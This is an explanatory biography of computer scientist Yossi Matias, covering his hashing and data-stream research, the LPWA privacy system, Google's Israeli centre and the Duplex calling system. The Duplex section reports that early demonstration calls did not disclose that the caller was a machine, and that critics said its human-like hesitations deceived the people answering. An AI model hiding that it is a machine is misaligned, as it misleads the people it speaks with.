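# Yossi Matias: a career from algorithms research to head of Google Research

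## Education, Bell Labs and Tel Aviv University, to 2006

Yossi Matias is an Israeli-American computer scientist and a vice president of Google. Since 2024 he has headed Google Research, the company's division for computing systems, algorithms and foundational machine learning, and applied science. Google DeepMind, a separate unit, builds the company's general AI models. Matias joined Google in 2006 to set up its research and development centre in Israel, which he ran before heading Google Research. He came from academic computer science, where his best-known work is a 1996 paper with Noga Alon and Mario Szegedy on data too large to store. The three won the 2005 Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science, for the paper.

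| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Doctorate, Tel Aviv University |
| By 1996, to at least 1998 | Research scientist, Bell Labs |
| By 1998; on leave by about 2008 | Computer science faculty, Tel Aviv University |
| From 1999 | Co-founder and chief executive, Zapper Technologies |
| Before 2006, exact dates unknown | Visiting professor, Stanford University |
| Undated | Chief technology officer and chief scientist, Hyperroll |
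| 2006 to 2024 | Head of Google's research and development centre in Israel |
| 2024 to present | Head of Google Research |

Matias's biographies rarely date his early posts, so several of these dates come from the affiliations on his papers and are only outer limits.

### Degrees and doctoral work

Matias earned a master's degree "with excellence" from the Weizmann Institute of Science and a doctorate "with distinction" from Tel Aviv University, according to his Stanford University web page (*Bio*). His earliest entry in DBLP, a computer science bibliography, is a 1987 paper on scrambling video, written with Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption system (*Yossi Matias*). He received his doctorate in 1992 for "Highly Parallel Randomized Algorithmics", a thesis supervised by Uzi Vishkin, a specialist in parallel computing, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project (*Yossi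 Matias*).

A randomized algorithm makes random choices and is correct, or nearly correct, with a stated probability. In one common type, the answer is always correct and the random choices affect only the running time, so the analysis gives an expected time, averaged over those choices. A parallel algorithm divides a task among many processors that work at once. A designer can make such an algorithm faster by using a wasteful number of processors, so theorists also look for "optimal speed-up". This means that the number of processors multiplied by the running time matches, up to a constant factor, the number of operations in the fastest one-processor method.

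Matias's work with Vishkin on hashing combined the two ideas. Suppose a program has to look up any of a million customers by a nine-digit number. A table with one cell for every possible number would have a billion cells, nearly all of them empty. A hash function instead maps each number to a cell in a much smaller table, but two customers may land in the same cell. In 1984 Michael Fredman, János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi had solved this problem for a single processor by picking a function at random to scatter the numbers among buckets, then finding another function for each bucket that puts its members in separate cells.

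In *On Parallel Hashing and Integer Sorting* (1990; published in the *Journal of Algorithms* in 1991), Matias and Vishkin presented a parallel algorithm for building a collision-free hash table. Given n numbers from an arbitrarily large range, the algorithm assigns each number its own cell in a table of size O(n), meaning at most a constant multiple of n. With n/log n processors, construction takes O(log n) expected time, and every later lookup takes constant time even in the worst case. For a million numbers, log₂ n is about 20, so some 50,000 processors would be expected to finish in a small multiple of 20 steps. The number of processors times the running time is proportional to n, and no serial method can improve on that by more than a constant factor, because it has to read all n numbers.

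Matias and Vishkin described the technique as a way of trading space for randomness, and they used it mainly for sorting. Methods that sort n items by comparing pairs need on the order of n log n steps. For integers between 1 and m, they had a deterministic algorithm that took O(n log log m) steps, but its memory grew as a power of m. Hashing cut the memory to O(n), but it required random choices and, in the parallel version, lengthened the running time by a factor of log log m. The gain applies only when m outgrows every fixed power of n, since below that an older method, radix sort, already runs in linear time. They left open whether randomization is better than determinism for sorting or whether an equally good deterministic algorithm was still to be found.

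Vishkin and Matias next worked on speed. They published a second paper on parallel hashing in 1991. In the same year, *Towards a theory of nearly constant time parallel algorithms* (Gil, Matias and Vishkin, 1991) showed that random choices could reduce parallel running times to O(log* n) with high probability. The function log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n before the result falls to 1. This running time is "nearly constant" because log* n is at most 5 for every n up to 2 to the power 65,536.

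### AQUA: approximate answers from small summaries

At Bell Labs, the research arm of Lucent Technologies in New Jersey, Matias turned to databases. A large company's data warehouse was stored on disks, and an exact answer to an analyst's question could take tens of minutes. The standard example was Walmart's record of its sales transactions, which took up several terabytes. Often the analyst wanted only a rough figure before deciding what to ask next.

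The AQUA project, short for Approximate Query Answering, added a second engine alongside the data warehouse to monitor new data as it loads and maintain synopses, compact summaries used to answer queries approximately. The engine first responds to a query with an estimate and a measure of its accuracy, such as a 95% confidence interval, and the user then decides whether to wait for the exact answer. *Synopsis Data Structures for Massive Data Sets*, by Gibbons and Matias, requires that a synopsis of a data set of size n grow more slowly than some power of n with an exponent below 1. A summary one tenth the size of the data would not qualify, because it would still outgrow the computer's memory as the data grew.

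In *New Sampling-Based Summary Statistics for Improving Approximate Query Answers*, Gibbons and Matias (1998) described one of the project's synopses, which they called a concise sample. It is a random sample that stores each repeated value once, with its count. In a sample from a table of sales, 500 copies of a popular product would take 500 words of memory, but the product and its count take two. The freed space holds more of the sample.

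Keeping the sample uniform while data arrives is harder, because nobody knows in advance how many sample points will fit. The algorithm admits each new record with probability 1/τ, where the threshold τ starts at 1. When memory runs out, it raises the threshold to a larger τ′ and keeps each existing sample point with probability τ/τ′, so the engine never has to go back to the disk. If τ goes from 10 to 20, each old point has a 1/2 chance of staying. Its overall chance of being in the sample is then 1/10 times 1/2, or 1/20, the same as the next new record's.

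Concise samples work well for "hot lists", such as the top-selling items in a database. Gibbons and Matias reported that an early version of the algorithm had been in use for over a year to detect fraud in telephone traffic. Because the engine prepares its summaries beforehand, its designers must know which columns of the data people will ask about. Online aggregation, a rival method of the time, scanned the data itself when a query came in and refined its estimate as it read more. It required less advance knowledge of the queries but many more disk reads.

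Matias wrote the 1997 AQUA white paper with Phillip Gibbons and Viswanath Poosala, and the 1998 system report has eight authors, according to his list *Recent Papers (1996+)*. After seeing a demonstration, a reviewer in Digital Review (1999) called AQUA the leading implementation of its approach, but the AQUA paper the review cites is by Swarup Acharya, Gibbons and Poosala, without Matias. His share of the credit is clearest for the sampling methods, where he is one of two authors.

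### The Janus function: one secret, many identities

Matias's other main project at Bell Labs dealt with privacy on the early web. Sites had begun to offer personal services in return for a username, a password and an e-mail address. People reused the same details everywhere, so sites could easily pool what they knew about a visitor, and a thief with one password could easily open several accounts. Matias writes on his Tel Aviv University project page, *LPWA*, that he launched the work in June 1996. It became the Lucent Personalized Web Assistant, or LPWA, which gave each user a different but permanent pseudonym at every site.

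*Consistent, Yet Anonymous, Web Access with LPWA* (Gabber, Gibbons and colleagues, 1999) describes the system from the user's side. At the start of a session, the user gives LPWA an e-mail address and a single secret. From then on, the browser's traffic passes through a proxy, an intermediate computer at Bell Labs. When a travel site asks the user to register, the user types \u for a username, \p for a password and \@ for an e-mail address. The proxy replaces these codes with made-up details for that site.

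The usernames and passwords come from the Janus function, for which Bleichenbacher, Gabber and colleagues (1998), in *On Secure and Pseudonymous Client-Relationships with Multiple Servers*, gave this construction:

J(c, s, p, t) = MAC_p(c ‖ s ‖ t)

Here c is the user's identity, s is the name of the site, p is the secret passphrase, and t is a tag that marks whether the result is a username or a password. The sign ‖ joins the items together. A message authentication code (MAC) is a standard cryptographic tool that turns a message and a key into a string of bits that nobody can feasibly predict without the key. A last step converts the bits into printable characters that a website will accept.

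All of the system's guarantees follow from this line. The same user at the same site always supplies the same inputs, so the function yields the same alias and the site recognizes a returning visitor. At a different site the alias changes unpredictably, so two sites that compare their records cannot tell that they share a customer. The proxy recomputes each alias when it needs it, so it keeps no table linking people to aliases that a thief could steal or a court could demand.

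Bleichenbacher and colleagues also explain why simpler choices fail. With an ordinary hash of the same inputs, someone who collected a user's aliases from many sites might work back to the passphrase, because hash functions are not designed to keep their inputs secret. A digital signature would resist forgery, but anyone could test a guess at the user's identity by checking the signature. The five authors call their MAC version a "new, simpler, and correct construction". It replaces the one that four of them had published a year earlier.

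LPWA's weak spot was its e-mail forwarding. To avoid keeping a table, it made each alias address by encrypting the user's real address under one fixed key, so anyone who obtained that key could unmask every user. Users of the public trial also had to trust the proxy itself, which received their secret. But the aliases gave them an unusually good spam filter. If a site sold its address list, the junk mail arrived at the alias made for that site, so the user could tell which site was responsible and block that one address.

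The trial opened in June 1997. By early 1999 it had attracted over 40,000 users, about 40% of whom had logged in more than once, though only 700 to 800 returning users logged in on a given day. According to Matias's page, the total eventually passed 100,000. Lucent built a venture called ProxyMate on the technology in 1999 and sold it in May 2000 to NaviPath, a company in the internet group CMGI, for a minority stake. Most of the LPWA papers list their authors alphabetically, so the order of names reveals little about who contributed what. The exception is a report on the system's design and implementation, which lists David Kristol first. Matias himself is the source for the claim that he started the project.

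### Tel Aviv, Stanford and the start-ups

Matias was already at Tel Aviv University during this work. The 1998 Janus paper lists both affiliations, and by February 1999 he was a senior lecturer at the university. He held an Alon Fellowship, an Israeli award for new faculty. He taught a course on algorithms for massive data sets four times between autumn 2002 and spring 2004, according to his faculty page. His research stayed close to the Bell Labs themes. For instance, he and Leon Portman built τ-Synopses, a system for managing many synopses at once. His biographies also mention a visiting professorship at Stanford, without dates.

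Matias also worked in business alongside his research. According to the Stanford biography, the only source for these roles, he co-founded Zapper Technologies in 1999 and was its chief executive, and he was chief technology officer and chief scientist of Hyperroll, a data analytics company that Oracle later acquired. Zapper worked on contextual search, which is also the subject of the 2001 paper "Placing Search in Context: The Concept Revisited". Lev Finkelstein is the first of its seven authors and Matias the third. Short queries are often ambiguous. "Jaguar", for example, may mean the animal or the car. In the paper's system, the user marks a word in a document, and the program uses the surrounding text to work out which meaning to search for. An extended version of the paper appeared in a journal the following year.

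Matias initially kept his faculty post at Tel Aviv University when he joined Google in 2006. His home page from about 2008, *Prof. Yossi Matias*, describes him as "currently on leave" from the university, and his Stanford biography, written in 2009 or later, also lists him as faculty on leave. By May 2025, DBLP's *Yossi Matias* listed the university as a former affiliation. His 2026 Google Research profile, *Yossi Matias*, also places the faculty post "prior to Google". He most likely left the university after a long leave, at some point after 2009, but none of these pages gives a date.

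## The 1996 paper on data streams and the 2005 Gödel Prize

AQUA's samples suited typical business data. Matias had already helped to answer the more basic question of how small a summary can be if it must guarantee a good estimate on any data. *The space complexity of approximating the frequency moments* (Alon, Matias and Szegedy, 1996) considers a program that reads a long sequence of items once, in order, without room to store them. Computer scientists now call such a sequence a data stream. Noga Alon was a mathematician at Tel Aviv University, Mario Szegedy worked at AT&T's research laboratories, and Matias was then at Bell Labs. They listed their names alphabetically and did not specify in the paper who did what.

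### What the frequency moments measure

If item i appears m_i times in a stream, the kth frequency moment, F_k, is the sum of m_i^k over all the items that appear. In the stream a, b, a, c, a, b, the counts are 3, 2 and 1. Any count to the power 0 is 1, so F_0 is the number of distinct items, here 3. F_1 is the length of the stream, here 6. F_2 is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, and it measures skew, or how unevenly the items occur. For a stream of length 6, F_2 ranges from 6, when every item is different, to 36, when they are all the same.

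A parallel database splits a table's rows among many processors, often by the value in some column. If half the rows share one value, one processor may end up with half the work, so it helps to know how skewed the values are before choosing how to split the table. Alon and colleagues wanted the database to update its estimate of F_2 as each record arrived. The obvious method is to keep a counter for every kind of item. This gives an exact answer, but a stream drawn from a billion network addresses would need a billion counters, and every update would be slow if these overflowed onto disk.

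Others had already found ways to estimate F_0 and F_1 with little memory. Robert Morris's 1978 counter stores roughly the logarithm of a count and advances at random, less often as the count grows. For a stream of length m, it needs only about log log m bits. In 1983 Philippe Flajolet and Nigel Martin estimated F_0 by hashing each item to a random-looking string of bits and keeping track of only the longest run of zeros at the end of any string. A string ends in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024, so a longest run of ten suggests about a thousand distinct items. Repeats make no difference, because an item always hashes to the same string.

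Flajolet and Martin's analysis assumed ideal hash functions. Alon and colleagues showed that a simple linear function is enough, and proved that for any c above 2, the estimate is wrong by more than a factor of c with probability at most 2/c. J. Ian Munro and Mike Paterson had studied streaming algorithms even earlier, in 1978, according to a reference page at EPFL, the Swiss technical university. The same page credits the 1996 paper with formalizing and popularizing the field. That seems fair, because the paper introduced the general problem for every k, a method for F_2 that uses very little memory, and proofs that no such method exists for some of the other moments.

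### The F_2 sketch

The program gives each kind of item a random sign, +1 or −1, with equal probability. It keeps one number, Z, which starts at 0, and adds each item's sign to Z as the item arrives. At the end, it outputs Z².

In the example, a contributes its sign three times, b twice and c once, so Z = ±3 ± 2 ± 1. With a plus sign for a, there are four possibilities:

| Sign of b | Sign of c | Z | Z² |
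|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 6 | 36 |
| + | − | 4 | 16 |
| − | + | 2 | 4 |
| − | − | 0 | 0 |

If a has a minus sign, the four squares are the same. They are equally likely, and their average is 56/4 = 14, which is F_2.

The same thing happens for any stream. Write σ_i for the sign of item i, so that Z is the sum of all the σ_i m_i. Squaring it gives

Z² = Σ m_i² σ_i² + 2 Σ m_i m_j σ_i σ_j,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different items. Since σ_i² is always 1, the first sum is F_2. In the second, σ_i σ_j is as likely to be −1 as +1, so each term averages zero.

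A single Z² is still a poor estimate. In the example it is never 14, and it can be as far off as 36. Its variance depends on the average of Z⁴, and expanding Z⁴ produces products of up to four different signs. Alon and colleagues therefore required the signs to be four-wise independent: the signs of any four items behave like four separate coin tosses. Every product then averages zero unless its signs pair off, which leaves

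Var(Z²) = 4 Σ m_i² m_j² ≤ 2F_2²,

again summing over pairs. For the example, the variance is 4 × (36 + 9 + 4) = 196, half of what the bound allows. The standard deviation is 14, as large as the answer itself.

Requiring only four-wise independence also saves memory. An item must receive the same sign every time it appears, so with fully independent signs the program would have to store a table of n signs, which the method is meant to avoid. Alon and colleagues instead used a construction from coding theory that supplies on the order of n² lists of signs. In a list picked at random, any four signs are independent. The program stores only which list it picked, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits, and computes each sign when needed.

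To get a usable estimate, the program runs many copies of this procedure side by side, each with its own signs, and averages their outputs. Averaging s copies divides the variance by s. For a relative error of λ, the paper uses 16/λ² copies, or 1,600 for an error of 10%, which reduces the variance to at most λ²F_2²/8. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the average is off by more than λF_2 is at most the variance divided by (λF_2)², and therefore at most one in eight.

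One in eight is too often, and by this inequality a thousandfold lower risk would take a thousand times as many copies. The median is much cheaper. The program computes several independent averages and outputs the middle one, which can be wrong only if at least half of them are wrong. With 15 averages, eight would have to miss at once, and the chance of that is below 1 in 5,000. The number of averages grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. In total, for a stream of length m, the memory is

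O(log(1/δ) × (log n + log m) / λ²) bits.

For a stream of a trillion items drawn from a billion addresses, fifteen averages of 1,600 copies each require 24,000 copies. Each copy needs about 100 bits for its running total and its choice of signs, so together they take some 300 kilobytes, compared with about 5 gigabytes for a full table of counters. Reducing the error from 10% to 1% takes a hundred times as much memory.

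Later researchers called these random signed sums "sketches". A sketch is a kind of synopsis, but unlike the concise samples in AQUA, it contains none of the items themselves. Because Z is a linear function of the counts, the program can also handle a deleted record by subtracting its sign. Two computers that use the same signs on different parts of a stream can add their totals to get Z for the whole stream.

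Both randomness and approximation are needed to save memory. Alon and colleagues proved that a deterministic program needs memory proportional to n even to estimate F_2 within 10%, as does a randomized program that must compute F_2 exactly. The same holds for every other moment with a whole-number k except F_1, the length of the stream.

### Higher moments and the disjointness argument

For general k, the paper gives a sampling method. The program picks a random position in the stream, stores the item there and counts how often it appears from that point on. If that count is r, the program outputs m(r^k − (r − 1)^k), where m is the length of the stream. An item that appears three times gives r = 3, 2 or 1, depending on which appearance the program picked. When the differences r^k − (r − 1)^k for these three values are added, the intermediate terms cancel and leave 3^k. In the example with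 k = 2, the six positions give 30, 18, 18, 6, 6 and 6, which also average 14.

This works for every k of 1 or more, but the memory needed grows as n^(1−1/k), apart from logarithmic factors. For F_2, that is the square root of n, or about 32,000 for a billion kinds of item. The corresponding factor for the sketch is log n, about 30. It was natural to hope that an equally clever trick would work for the higher moments too.

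Alon, Matias and Szegedy proved that for k of 6 or more there is none. Their proof used communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each holds part of the data. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a set of numbers between 1 and n and want to know whether the sets overlap. Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger had shown that Alice and Bob must exchange on the order of n bits, even if they may toss coins and sometimes err.

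Suppose a streaming program could estimate the largest count in a stream to within a third, using little memory. Alice could run it on her set and send Bob the contents of its memory, and Bob could continue with his own set. The largest count is 1 if the sets do not overlap and 2 if they do. The estimate is accurate enough to distinguish the two, so Alice's one message would be enough for Bob to tell whether the sets overlap. The program's memory must therefore be on the order of n bits. This is a worst-case result, but the paper adds that Gibbons and others had a small-memory method for listing the most popular items that worked well on distributions found in practice.

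The lower bound on memory for estimating F_k uses a game with s players, each holding a set of t numbers. The sets either have nothing in common or all share exactly one number. Together they hold about n/2 numbers, so F_k is about n/2 if they have nothing in common. With s = n^(1/k), a shared number appears s times and adds s^k = n, which roughly triples F_k. An estimate accurate to within 10% would detect the difference. Alon and colleagues proved that the players must exchange a total of at least on the order of t/s³ bits to tell the two cases apart. They can do so by running the program on each set in turn, passing its memory along fewer than s times. Since t is on the order of n/s, the memory must be at least on the order of n/s⁵, or n^(1−5/k). This bound grows with n only when k is above 5, but they conjectured that every k above 2 requires memory that grows as some power of n.

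Others confirmed the conjecture within a decade. In 2003 Amit Chakrabarti, Subhash Khot and Xiaodong Sun improved the bound for the game to about n/s bits, a result that Braverman and Zamir (2024), in *Optimality of Frequency Moment Estimation*, recount. Dividing by s again gives a memory of n/s², or n^(1−2/k). In 2005 Piotr Indyk and David Woodruff found an algorithm that matches this up to logarithmic factors for every k above 2. Braverman, Katzman and colleagues (2018), in *Approximating Large Frequency Moments with $O(n^{1-2/k})$ Bits*, removed those factors for k above 3 and a fixed error. For a billion kinds of item, leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds come to:

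| k | 1996 algorithm, n^(1−1/k) | 1996 lower bound, n^(1−5/k) | Later answer, n^(1−2/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 million | None | 1,000 |
| 6 | 32 million | 32 | 1 million |
| 10 | 126 million | 32,000 | 16 million |

For the larger values of k, the 1996 algorithm was much nearer the truth than the 1996 lower bound.

Alon, Matias and Szegedy also asked which other functions of the counts a program can estimate in small memory. In *Streaming Space Complexity of Nearly All Functions of One Variable*, Braverman, Chestnut and colleagues (2016) found that such a function must not grow much faster than the square, fall too steeply or fluctuate too erratically. The limit of roughly quadratic growth therefore applies to far more functions than the frequency moments.

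The F_2 sketch has needed little improvement. For two decades, the best lower bound was on the order of log n + 1/λ² bits, which left open a large saving over the sketch's (log n)/λ². Braverman and Zamir showed that the sketch is within a constant factor of the best possible unless λ is close to 1/√n or smaller. In 2026 Zamir proved that for errors below 1/√n a program has to store essentially the whole stream. Swartworth, Woodruff and Zhou (2026) settled the last part of the formula in *High Probability Streaming Lower Bounds for $F_2$ Estimation*, where they showed that the factor of log(1/δ), which comes from taking medians to make the estimate reliable, is also unavoidable. These results cover streams in which items are added but never deleted.

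### Join sizes and the prizes

In 1999 the three authors returned to databases with Phillip Gibbons, Matias's colleague on AQUA. A join combines two tables by matching rows that share a value, such as the same customer. Before running a query over several tables, a database estimates how large each join would be so that it can choose an efficient order. *Tracking join and self-join sizes in limited storage* gave algorithms that maintain these estimates in little memory as records are added and deleted.

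A table's join with itself has F_2 rows, so the 1996 sketch already estimates its size. To estimate the size of a join between two different tables, the program can keep a sketch of each, using the same signs for both, and multiply the two totals. Suppose customers a, b and c placed 3, 2 and 1 orders, and a made 1 complaint and b made 4. The join of orders with complaints has 3 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 11 rows. The product (±3 ± 2 ± 1)(±1 ± 4) also averages 11, because the cross terms again cancel.

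The 1996 paper won the Gödel Prize in 2005, for the version published in the *Journal of Computer and System Sciences* in 1999. In the citation, ACM SIGACT's *2005 Gödel Prize*, the award committee wrote that the work "laid the foundations of the analysis of data streams using limited memory". The committee singled out the sketches and the unexpected result on F_2, and credited the paper's simplicity and wide applicability with creating the fields of streaming and sketching algorithms. It also named practical uses, chiefly planning database queries and monitoring network traffic. The committee overstated one result when it credited the authors with showing that no analogous result holds for higher moments, because in 1996 they had proved this only for k of 6 or more.

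In the lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), Tim Roughgarden calls the 1996 paper the one that "kickstarted the field" and writes that researchers on data streams have been "obsessed" with frequency moments ever since. In *The quantum complexity of approximating the frequency moments* (2018), Montanaro built the 1996 estimator for F_2 into a quantum algorithm.

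In 2009 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) elected Matias a Fellow "for contributions to the analysis of large data sets and data streams". He had been at Google for three years by then, but Alfred Spector, the company's head of research at the time, wrote in *Four Googlers elected ACM Fellows* (2009) that the honour was more for earlier work. Spector listed the Gödel Prize paper, the research on synopses with Gibbons, a data compression technique called flexible parsing, and a method, devised with Guy Blelloch and Gibbons, for scheduling work across processors with guaranteed limits on memory use.

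The ACM also gave Alon, Gibbons, Matias and Szegedy its 2019 Paris Kanellakis Theory and Practice Award (UMIACS, 2020). According to Princeton University, the $10,000 award goes to theoretical work with a "significant and demonstrable effect on the practice of computing". It recognized a series of papers from the late 1990s, so it included Gibbons, who did not co-write the 1996 paper. Carnegie Mellon University, where Gibbons is a professor, described the group's algorithms as still "the core approach for streaming big data".

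## Google's Israeli centre, Search and Duplex, 2006 to 2024

### Two centres become one

Google's first research and development centre in Israel was in Haifa. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that the company had hired Yoelle Maarek, a search specialist who had spent 17 years at IBM Research, to run it and planned to open it in the second quarter of 2006. In October 2006 Google announced a second centre, in Tel Aviv, headed by Matias, according to Globes (2006). By June 2007 Tel Aviv had 30 employees and Haifa 20, according to Softpedia's *The Mountain View company opens a new center* (2007), which relied on a Reuters report.

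Google later combined the two into a single centre under Matias. Accounts differ on whether Maarek had already left. Globes' 2024 article *Google Israel R&D head Yossi Matias moving to global role* says she left in 2008 to run Yahoo's development centre, a year before the merger. But Globes' *Google Israel restructures*, published at the time of the merger, says she would lead the new centre's expanded work on search. The older report is better evidence, so she was probably still at Google when it announced the merger. Google then had 80 employees in Israel, 50 of them in Tel Aviv, and Matias told Globes that both offices would stay open for the time being.

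By about 2014 the centre had over 400 engineers, according to Tel Aviv University's *TAU professor becomes Google VP*. They worked on search, data analytics, Gmail, YouTube and the infrastructure behind large internet services. In April 2024 Globes put Google's research and development workforce in Israel at about 2,000, working in fields that included cloud computing, artificial intelligence and chips. Matias's Google Research profile gives an undated figure of over 2,500 "on staff". The two later figures need not conflict, because "staff" may include people in sales and other jobs outside research and development. The 2014 figure covers only engineers, so comparing it with either later figure probably overstates the growth.

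### Autocomplete, Trends and the vice-presidency

Alongside his job in Israel, Matias spent over a decade in the leadership of Google Search. According to his Google Research profile, he worked there on Autocomplete, which suggests whole queries as the user types; Google Trends, which charts how often people search for a term; Search Console, a tool for website owners; and the results for weather, sports and dictionary entries.

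At least three people can claim some credit for Autocomplete. According to the 2024 Globes article, Maarek led the development of its forerunner, Google Suggest. Her team launched it on Google's home page in 2008. Swift (2010) reported in *Google's 'search czar' in touch with world's curiosity* that Ben Gomes, an engineer at the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California, was then responsible for shaping the suggestions. NoCamels, an Israeli news site that interviewed Matias, credits engineers in Israel with developing both Autocomplete and Trends under his supervision.

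These accounts are compatible. Maarek's team most likely built the early product, Matias oversaw the Israeli engineers who continued it after the merger, and Gomes was responsible for what users saw across Google. If so, Matias managed the development of Autocomplete but did not originate it. His credit for Trends is based on his own biographies and the NoCamels article.

Google made him a vice president in 2014. He continued to run the Israeli centre and lead some of the Search team's global projects. In Tel Aviv University's announcement, he described a move away from the "ten blue links" of the results page towards phones that give people information with almost no effort. He said that typing on a phone was slow, so people could now talk to Google instead. In 2018 his teams had a program that could hold conversations with other people on a user's behalf.

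### Heritage collections and Campus Tel Aviv

The Israeli centre also put historical collections online. According to Matias's Stanford University biography, early ones included the photo archive of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, and the Dead Sea Scrolls. According to his later Google Research profile, he pioneered the initiative, which covered hundreds of collections, including Nelson Mandela's archive, and he helped establish Google Arts & Culture, the company's platform for museums and archives.

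In December 2012 Google opened Campus Tel Aviv, a building for start-ups. It offered event space, a "device lab" where developers could test their software on many kinds of hardware, and access to Google staff, according to Google's *Supporting Israel’s “start-up nation”*. Its main programme was Launch Pad, a two-week course in design, product strategy and marketing for more than 100 start-ups a year. Matias traced the idea partly to a class in cloud and web development that he and his team taught at Tel Aviv University, in which students built new products in groups. He called it "de facto a class in entrepreneurship". His profile lists him as the Campus's founding lead and credits him with the Google for Startups Accelerator, a later programme that Google extended to other regions.

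### How Duplex worked

On 8 May 2018 Yaniv Leviathan and Matias, by then a vice president of engineering, announced Google's Duplex, a program that made telephone calls. *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) described a system that could book a table, make a hair appointment or ask a shop about its holiday hours, in a voice that sounded human. Leviathan led the project, and Matan Kalman was an engineering manager on it.

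A user asked the Google Assistant, the company's voice-controlled helper, for an appointment, and Duplex phoned the business in the background. Each time the person at the other end spoke, the system went through three steps:

1. Speech recognition software turned the sound into text.
2. A recurrent neural network, a type that processes a sequence in order and retains some memory of what came before, produced the text of a reply.
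3. A speech synthesizer read the reply aloud.

The engineers trained Duplex's network on anonymized phone conversations. A restaurant employee who says "OK for 4" may mean four o'clock or four people, and the meaning may depend on something said several sentences earlier. The engineers therefore gave the network the history of the conversation as well as the latest sentence, along with features of the audio and details of the request, such as the service wanted and the current time of day.

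The timing of Duplex's replies also mattered. People expect an instant response to "hello?", so Duplex bypassed the network and used a faster, cruder method that could respond in under a tenth of a second. After a complicated sentence, a longer pause sounded more natural. The engineers also added "hmm" and "uh", which covered the joins between differently recorded pieces of speech and filled the time while the system was processing. In Google's user studies, conversations with these hesitations sounded more natural.

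Duplex could do all this only in what Leviathan and Matias called closed domains, subjects narrow enough for the engineers to explore thoroughly. It could not hold an open-ended conversation. A call to book a table nearly always concerns the day, the time, the number of guests and a name. Scott Huffman, a Google vice president, told Fortune (2018) that a lot can happen in such a call, "but on the other hand not that many things".

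The engineers trained the part of Duplex that interpreted speech separately for each task, although the tasks shared one body of recorded calls. When they added a new kind of call, experienced operators listened to Duplex's calls to businesses and corrected it in real time until it was good enough to call alone. It still monitored itself and passed a call to a human operator when the request was too complex. Leviathan and Matias wrote that Duplex completed most of its tasks without help, but they gave no figure.

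### The dispute over disclosure

At Google's developer conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai played recordings of Duplex calling a hair salon and a restaurant, and the audience cheered. Meyer (2018) objected in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex’s Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* that the people who answered the phone apparently had no idea they were talking to a machine. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci singled out Duplex's hesitations, which she said Google was using "to deceive the human on the other end".

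Leviathan and Matias had written that transparency was "a key part" of a good experience for businesses, but they said only that Google would experiment with the right approach over the coming months. Two days after the announcement, the company promised to build disclosure into the product. Montgomery reported in *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls* that Google would not say whether that meant telling people that the caller was an AI, that it might be recording them, or something else. Later in 2018, Google gave journalists new demonstrations in which Duplex identified itself, according to Silicon UK's *Google’s Duplex Now Identifies Itself As A Robot* (2018).

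The critics were right about the recordings, but Google could meet their objection without making the voice less natural, because a program can say that it is a machine and still speak so that the listener doesn't have to adapt to it. A year later a restaurant manager in Albany, California, took a call in which Duplex introduced itself as Google's automated booking service. He asked it to repeat the date and party size several times, then asked whether there would be children. Duplex replied that it was booking for a client and was not sure. The manager knew beforehand that journalists were testing the system, but he still said that it was "like a real person talking".

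That call was part of a test reported in The New York Times' *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019). By then Duplex was available in 43 US states, according to Newcomb's *Google’s AI Assistant Wants to Make Restaurant Reservations For You* (2019). The newspaper's reporters secured four bookings, three of them made by people. One caller, a man with an Irish accent, laughed and said no when a waiter asked whether he was a robot. Google later confirmed that he worked in a call centre.

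The New York Times concluded that humans still did most of the work, but Google's figures suggest otherwise. The company said that people started about 25% of the calls and stepped into about 15% of those that the machine started. If so, the machine handled about 64% of all calls alone (85% of the remaining 75%). Four bookings are too few to contradict that. Google said it used people when, for example, it was unsure whether a restaurant took reservations or suspected that the user was a spammer. It had not mentioned human callers in its first presentation.

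In October 2020, Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* reported that 99% of Duplex calls were entirely automated, that Duplex had completed more than a million bookings, and that it always told people they were speaking to an automated system. The jump from 64% may partly reflect a change in the type of calls. By then Google was also using Duplex to phone businesses about their opening hours and takeaway service, a simpler task than making a booking, and had made over 3 million updates to its listings this way. The same technology powered Hold for Me, a feature that waits on hold and alerts the user when someone answers.

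The booking service never became very popular, and its prompts gradually disappeared from the Assistant, according to a November 2025 news report, *Google is rolling out conversational shopping—and ads—in AI Mode search*. That month Google brought Duplex back in a feature called "Let Google Call", upgraded with its Gemini AI models. A shopper looking for a toy nearby, for example, answers a few questions, and the system phones local shops to ask about stock, prices and special offers, according to Google's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*. The shopper gets the answers by text or e-mail.

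Google's help page for businesses now also lists appointment bookings and restaurant waiting times. The service covers the United States except Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. Google monitors and records the calls, and a business can opt out by telling the caller to stop.

### Flood forecasting

Matias's Google Research profile also names him as founding lead of AI for Social Good, Google's programme for applying AI to social and environmental problems, and credits him with leading its work on crisis response. The best-documented part of that work is flood forecasting, which he announced on the company's blog in September 2018. The main scientific account is *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. Matias is the last of its 18 authors.

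Hydrologists normally tune a forecasting model to each river, using long records from a gauge that measures its flow. Only a few per cent of the world's watersheds, the areas of land that drain into a river, have gauges, and poor countries have the fewest records. Yet low- and middle-income countries are home to almost 90% of the 1.8 billion people at risk from floods. The paper examined whether one model, trained on rivers with gauges, could forecast floods on rivers without them.

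The model consists of two long short-term memory networks, which are recurrent networks designed to retain information over long sequences. The first processes the past 365 days of weather over the watershed, including rain, snow and temperature, along with fixed facts about its geography and geology. Its final state feeds into the second network, which adds the weather forecast for the next seven days and produces a range of likely flows for each day, with probabilities. The researchers took the middle value of each range and averaged the results of three separately trained copies. The model does not use measurements of the river's flow as input, so it can run where nobody has measured the flow.

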